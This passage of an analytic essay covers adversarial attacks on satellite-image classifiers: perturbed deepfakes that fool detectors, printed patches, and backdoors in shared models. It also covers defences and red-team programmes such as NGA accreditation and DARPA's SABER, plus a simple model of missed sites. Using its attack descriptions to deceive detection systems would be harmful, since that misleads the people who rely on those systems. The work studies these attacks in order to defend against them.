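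A fake satellite image can be altered to deceive detection software as well as people. In *Classification of Deepfake Satellite Images Containing Adversarial Perturbations using Machine Learning*, Jutras studied fakes with an added perturbation that makes a detector accept them as real. Two black-box attacks succeeded every time. Jutras then tested two defences, one that cleans the image first and a detector called D4, and the attacks' success rate fell to 1% in some cases. On fakes made by GANs, D4 reached an average precision of up to 98%, against 90% for the cleaning method. Because the attacks were black-box, these figures don't show how D4 would perform against an attacker who had its weights.

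None of these incidents was an adversarial attack on a working classifier of overhead images. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) goes further in its description of the *SABER* research programme, stating that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This is not very reassuring, because the military has little ability to test the systems it has deployed, according to the same description. A successful attack might also go unnoticed, since it would leave a normal-looking image with a plausible label, and an intelligence agency that discovered one might keep it secret.

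### Accreditation and red teams

NGA's main response has been to vet models before analysts use them. In August 2024 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of the procedures for developing and testing a model. It therefore examines how developers work, which is different from attacking the finished network. A team could choose its data well, document every test and still produce a model that collapses under AutoAttack, as all 23 classifiers in the benchmark by Mei and colleagues did.

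The agency also began a training course in 2024 for people who write or use such software. By May 2026 it was inviting companies to put their computer vision models through a 90-day validation process. ISS Tracker reported that an accredited model could give a company an advantage in bidding for government contracts. This incentive will make models harder to fool only if the validation includes strong attacks adapted to each model.

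DARPA announced a research programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to develop general defences. Its newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on testing. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. SABER is to assemble a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military systems under realistic conditions for 24 months.

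The test systems are an autonomous ground vehicle with colour cameras and LiDAR, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much inside knowledge helps. Nearly all the field evidence so far lacks that comparison. The team must also consider how to affect several sensors, so its results may show how much protection a second sensor gives. The drone results could be relevant to aerial images, but SABER's test systems include no satellite-image classifier.

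In February 2026 DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract for the defence company BAE Systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the company will combine physical objects, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare.

Rules for using the results are less developed. Pierson finds little military or intelligence doctrine on handling a model's confidence scores, recording its uncertainty, or auditing decisions that people and software make together. The US can withhold commercial images during an operation, which limits who sees them but does not check the software that analyzes them.

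### The dispute over how much it matters

Sceptics argue that anyone who wants to deceive a satellite has easier methods. In 2020 Azerbaijan flew 11 unmanned Soviet-era aircraft to bait Armenia's air defences into firing and revealing their positions. *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (Townsend, 2021) describes this tactic and the ground-based lasers that Russia and China are developing against low-orbit imaging satellites. Neither method requires a surrogate model or knowledge of how a network was trained. RAND's printed patches stopped working above about 30 m, and In-Q-Tel found the patches it tested easy to detect.

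These examples make a strong case against patches as a battlefield weapon, but a weaker one against altered files and poisoned training data. A decoy protects one place and needs people to build and move it, whereas a backdoor in a widely used model could affect every image that contains the trigger. A satellite operator would also tend to notice a laser, but might see nothing wrong with an altered file. But as RAND objected, someone who can reach the file may have simpler ways to do harm.

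War on the Rocks published a broader argument that AI may help those who hide as much as those who search. The article criticizes the common belief that better sensors will soon leave nothing hidden as more wishful than technical. Because its argument covers all kinds of deception, it supports concern about relying on automated readings but doesn't show that adversarial examples are the most likely problem.

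The sceptics' other main point is that analysts check the important cases. Pierson's account supports this for now, since she complains that American analysts do too much by hand. But she also reports that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War effort processed in a year. Townsend partly explains the increase. An older large commercial satellite could photograph about 680,000 km² a day, so it would need about seven months to cover the Earth's land once. By late 2017 the company Planet could photograph the whole Earth in a day, though with pixels 3 to 5 m wide.

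A simple model shows what happens when the number of analysts doesn't keep up. Let the software miss a share m of the sites that matter, let people miss a share h of those in the images they examine, and let r be the share of images they examine. If a site goes unnoticed only when nobody and nothing reports it, the share missed is

m · (1 − r) + m · h · r

If an attack makes the software miss 90% of sites and people miss 10%, then 9% of sites go unnoticed when analysts look at every image, and about 50% when they look at half. If the number of images then grows tenfold with the same attack and staff, analysts see 5% of the images and 86% of sites go unnoticed. These figures are based on the assumptions that analysts choose images at random and that their mistakes are independent of the software's. In practice, analysts look first at places they already consider important, so they would miss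 far fewer known bases than these figures suggest, but this would not be much help in finding unknown ones.

Pierson's remedy for the flood of images is to let software search first and make manual scanning an exception that analysts have to justify. People would then examine mainly what the software had flagged. With the same invented figures, a site would go unnoticed if the software missed it, or if it flagged the site and the analyst wrongly dismissed it:

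m + (1 − m) · h = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%

That is far worse than 9%, but hardly worse than 86%. The harm her proposal would do under attack therefore depends on how much of the imagery people would otherwise have examined. Analysts already study a short list of missile bases every day, so giving up manual scanning there would remove a real safeguard. Little would be lost for the millions of images that nobody would have opened, and the software may find things in them that would have gone unseen.

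Pierson does acknowledge the security problem. She says adoption is slow partly because agencies expect AI to be accurate, explainable and resistant to manipulation all at once, a higher standard than they apply to human analysts. The higher standard is partly justified, because a weakness in a shared model affects every office that uses it, not just the images one analyst reviews. She wants the change made between 2026 and 2030. If SABER's 24 months run from the BAE contract, its tests will end in early 2028, when agencies following her timetable would already be redesigning their work around the software.
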